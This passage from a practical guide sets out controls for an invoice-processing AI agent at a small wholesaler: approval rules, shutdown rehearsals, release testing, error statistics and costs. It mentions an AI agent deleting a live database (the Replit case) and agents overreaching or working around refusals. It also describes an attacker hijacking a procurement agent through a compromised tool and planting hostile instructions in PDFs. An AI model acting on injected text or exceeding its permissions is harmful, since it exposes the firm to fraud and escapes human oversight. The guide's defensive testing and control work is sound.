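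| Needs approval | The finance manager approves larger debts. The accounts payable manager approves invoices that do not match their orders. |
| People only | Releasing payments, creating suppliers and changing bank details. Staff confirm new details by phoning a number already on file. |
| Outside text | Only the reader, which has no tools, receives emails and PDFs. The rest of the system receives checked fields. |
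| Records | The log server keeps every tool call, refusal and approval for six years, and copies of emails for one. Neither the agent nor its administrator can edit the log. |
| Checks | A program compares the log with the ledger daily and the ledger with the bank statement weekly. A clerk rechecks 20 random entries a week. |
| Stopping | Any clerk may stop the agent. IT then cancels its credentials, and clerks process urgent invoices by hand. Only the owner may restart it, after someone has found the cause and tested the repair. |
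| Rehearsal | Staff rehearse a shutdown every March and September. |
| Changes | A listed event suspends approval for whatever changed until it passes the tests. |
| Expiry | Approval ends after 12 months unless the owner renews it. |

A clerk can read this policy in a few minutes. It leaves out many details, such as how the software checks each field, because those belong in technical documents that change more often.

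### Events that reopen an approval

The joint guidance describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's own account did everything.

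The example is invented but plausible. A yearly review might have missed the problem for eleven months. A rule that reopened the first agent's approval whenever another agent started using its output would have prompted a review when it was needed.

| Event | What to do before full use resumes |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Run the whole release test, with the old version still doing the work |
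| Changed prompt | Replay past tasks and the hostile documents |
| New tool, data source or connected agent | Check the new combination of permissions, then plant hostile text in the new source |
| Higher limit | Recalculate the greatest possible loss and ask who would bear it |
| Incident or near miss | Find the cause and add a test that would have caught it |
| Supplier's change of terms | Check liability, data retention and notice periods |

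The wholesaler needs a definition of an incident, or staff will argue about whether one has happened. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, says a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. If the invoice agent tries to create a purchase order and the permission system blocks it, that would probably be a near miss.

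Copying this definition unchanged would leave a gap in the wholesaler's policy. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker instructed it, so a hijacked agent does not by itself create a control incident. That distinction is useful for studying how models behave, but the wholesaler wants a review whether or not someone instructed the action. Its policy should cover any action outside the agent's permissions, whoever prompted it.

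NIST, NSA and CISA also advise giving outsiders a way to report problems. A supplier who receives a strange query from the agent may notice a fault before the wholesaler does, and needs a contact address that a person checks.

### When the model changes but its name does not

Developers commonly offer a model under both a general name and an exact version number. A company that uses the general name may start getting a newer version without having changed anything. Even if the version stays the same, the developer can change the default settings or the filters around the model.

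A setting's effect can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2 says the amount of thinking at each "effort" level can differ between models, and tells customers to retest the levels when they switch. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a turn before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium effort. The wholesaler's agent might process 25 of 40 invoices and offer to continue later, with nobody there to accept.

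Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. This may well solve the early stopping, but it could also encourage an agent to work around a refusal, so the wholesaler should rerun its tests for overreach after adding the instruction.

With Fable 5.2, a stored conversation can fail if the wholesaler edits the instructions at its start and then resumes it. The wholesaler should therefore change these instructions only between invoices.

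Version pinning means requesting an exact model version every time. It prevents most silent changes and lets the customer log which version did the work. But the developer will eventually retire that version, and until then the customer misses improvements such as better resistance to prompt injection. Pinning also doesn't freeze the filters or other software around the model.

A contract can cover some of what pinning does not. The wholesaler would want notice before the developer retires a version or changes its safeguards or how long it keeps data, and the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one. If the tests take five weeks, 30 days' notice is too short. A small customer on standard terms probably can't negotiate any of this, though a bank might.

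The wholesaler can test for changes itself. Every night, it could run the same 50 invoices, all ones the current version always gets right, through the agent in a test copy. If an update made the model misread 1 invoice in 20, there would be a 92% chance of at least one error on the first night (1 − 0.95^50), but a rarer fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

EFR also suggests using models from several providers, so that one bad update does less harm. That makes sense for a bank, but the wholesaler would have to test and maintain prompts for two models, and its clerks are probably a cheaper fallback.

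### Testing a release

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report drew on advice from leading AI developers, argue that companies need criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, and should keep reviewing its approval. The wholesaler's release test could have five steps.

1. **Write the pass conditions first.** They might be no forbidden action, no payment to a wrong account, at most 1 wrong accounting code in 100 invoices, and a report of every check the agent could not complete. Somebody who chooses the conditions after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the agent has met.

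2. **Replay past tasks.** The tester takes 1,000 of last year's invoices, including the year-end rush, credit notes and suppliers who write only once a year. The test copy must hold the ledger as it stood before each invoice arrived, or the agent will correctly reject all 1,000 as duplicates. A program compares the agent's entries with the clerks'. A person settles the differences, since the clerks will sometimes have been wrong. Anthropic's advice, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, is to grade with fixed rules where possible, with a model where necessary, and with people where the result needs further checking.

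3. **Plant faults and hostile documents.** The tester makes the warehouse system time out, leaves an administrator's password in a shared folder, and hides instructions in PDFs. Each case needs several runs because a model can respond differently to the same text. If another AI system writes the attacks, the test copy must have no route to live systems. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI for such attacks only where actions outside the exercise could not harm critical systems.

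4. **Run the agent beside staff without the power to act.** It reads the day's real invoices with a read-only credential and writes its proposed entries to a separate file, which the clerks don't see until they have finished. Four weeks gives about 800 comparisons. Real work also gives the model fewer signs that this is a test. This step can't show how the agent handles a failed posting, because it never posts anything.

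5. **Widen access in stages.** The agent might only draft for two weeks, then post matched invoices of up to £500, then work up to its full limits. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and another for going back. One serious error, for example, could return the agent to drafting. Bengio and colleagues describe an AWS design that reduces an agent's autonomy automatically after a security event.

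Step 4 can take less work for a new version of an approved agent. The new version runs beside the old one for a week, and a clerk checks only the invoices on which they differ. This misses any mistake that both versions make, but the weekly recheck of random entries may catch those.

The joint guidance also recommends being able to return to a version that worked. The wholesaler should save the model version, prompt and agent software together, because an old prompt with a new model is a combination that nobody has tested.

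### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 test invoices without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly:

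upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the test can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 100 serious errors a year in the wholesaler's 10,000 invoices.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
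| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

One failure makes the test longer. To put the bound at 1% with a single error, the wholesaler would need about 475 runs.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the real work. Three hundred invoices from six suppliers with six layouts are closer to six tests than to 300, and invoices from a quiet month are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in December. The rule doesn't apply to hostile documents, because an attacker looks for wording that makes the agent fail.

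The wholesaler could afford the computing for 30,000 runs, which would cost £3,000 at an assumed 10p each. But it receives only 10,000 invoices a year, so it would need three years of invoices, with a correct answer for each. It would then have to repeat the test for the next model, and Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within six months.

A limit takes much less work and can be set in a few minutes. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 invoices, the wholesaler can expect about one a year, however carefully it tested. With the £5,000 limit, one such error can add at most £5,000 to the payment batch without approval. Tests are good at finding common faults, but the company has to contain rare and costly ones with limits and the ban on the agent changing bank details.

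### How far the security bodies' advice helps

The most convenient checklist comes from OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes security guidance. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, including hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The wholesaler could write beside each risk the control that deals with it or the reason it doesn't apply. For example, unexpected code execution hardly applies to an agent with no tool for running code.

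The list is less reliable about causes. It uses the Replit deletion as its example of a "rogue agent", which suggests that the model was at fault. A company that based its policy on that label might look for a safer model and leave the agent's access to the live database unchanged.

OWASP's separate list for all applications built on language models puts more weight on permissions. In the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) announced in September, the third-ranked risk is excessive agency, which means giving a system more access or freedom than its task needs. Contributors compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the two agreed most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for agents, but the four incidents described earlier also suggest that the risk is serious.

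NIST's detailed advice is unfinished. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project will adapt NIST's large catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, but the overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals on 20 October 2026. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft glossary of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. The wholesaler can adopt the glossary's terms later. For now, it should be wary of a vendor that claims its agent meets NIST's control overlay for agents.

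The six agencies' joint guidance is the most useful of these documents for a policy, and the strictest. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

Read literally, that would rule out the wholesaler's agent, which handles suppliers' data and prepares payments. But the same document recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, which would be pointless if agents were never involved in them. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent take only low-risk actions without approval. Posting a matched invoice qualifies, because staff can reverse it until the money leaves. Adding a £5,000 debt to the batch is harder to call low-risk, and a cautious company could leave that step to a clerk.

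The guidance includes no data on how well its recommendations work or what they cost. It contains well over a hundred recommendations, so a small firm has to choose among them.

### What control costs

Processing 10,000 invoices a year by hand, at five minutes each, takes 833 hours. If the earlier assumptions hold and each review takes 20 hours, which is a guess, the agent's controls use up a good part of those hours.

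| Staff time in a year | Hours |
|---|---|
| Approvals, 18 minutes a day | 75 |
| Checking alarms, 12 minutes a day | 50 |
| Rechecking 20 entries a week | 83 |
| 500 invoices that the reader cannot handle | 42 |
| Two half-day rehearsals for four people | 32 |
| Four reviews with release tests | 80 |
| **Total** | **362** |

The wholesaler saves 471 hours, a little over half the saving calculated without controls. Set-up and software charges reduce it further.

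At £20 an hour, the controls cost £7,240 a year, which is less than one stolen payment for the office chairs. Nobody knows how often they would prevent such a loss. Even without an agent, the wholesaler would need some of them, such as the phone call about new bank details, to guard against ordinary fraud.

Volume matters more, because the rehearsals and reviews take 112 hours no matter how few invoices arrive. At 2,000 invoices a year, the agent would save 167 hours of processing but require about 162 hours of control, so it would hardly be worth having.

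An agent that only drafts may be the better choice even at 10,000 invoices. A clerk would check and post each of the 9,500 drafts, and the company could drop the separate approvals, alarms and rechecks, which take 208 hours. The two arrangements need the same staff time if checking a draft takes about 80 seconds. If checking is faster, the drafting agent is safer and also needs less staff time. This comparison ignores approval fatigue, which would make the clerks' checks less effective.

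### Where a small firm could start

The joint guidance suggests reducing or eliminating low-value work before introducing any agent. If a stationery supplier sends 30 small invoices a month, asking for one monthly invoice instead removes 348 invoices a year and needs no controls.

If the firm still wants an agent, it could do the work in this order, which puts cheap protection against irreversible losses first.

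1. List the agents already in use and cancel any borrowed logins. This might take an afternoon.
2. Give the invoice agent its own account, block it from changing suppliers' bank details, and set a limit on amounts.
3. Put a backup where the agent's credential can't reach it, and try the stop control once.
4. Turn on the log and adopt the one-page policy.
5. Let the agent draft for a month while clerks post, and count its mistakes.
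6. Widen its access only if the hours saved justify the extra checks.

Steps 1 to 3 need to be in place before the agent starts work, because they limit what it can destroy or give away on its first day. Statistical alarms, a second model to monitor the first, and a design like CaMeL can wait until the agent does more. The vendor of a ready-made agent may not offer some of these controls. If it doesn't offer the block on bank details or the limit on amounts, the firm should use the agent only for drafting.
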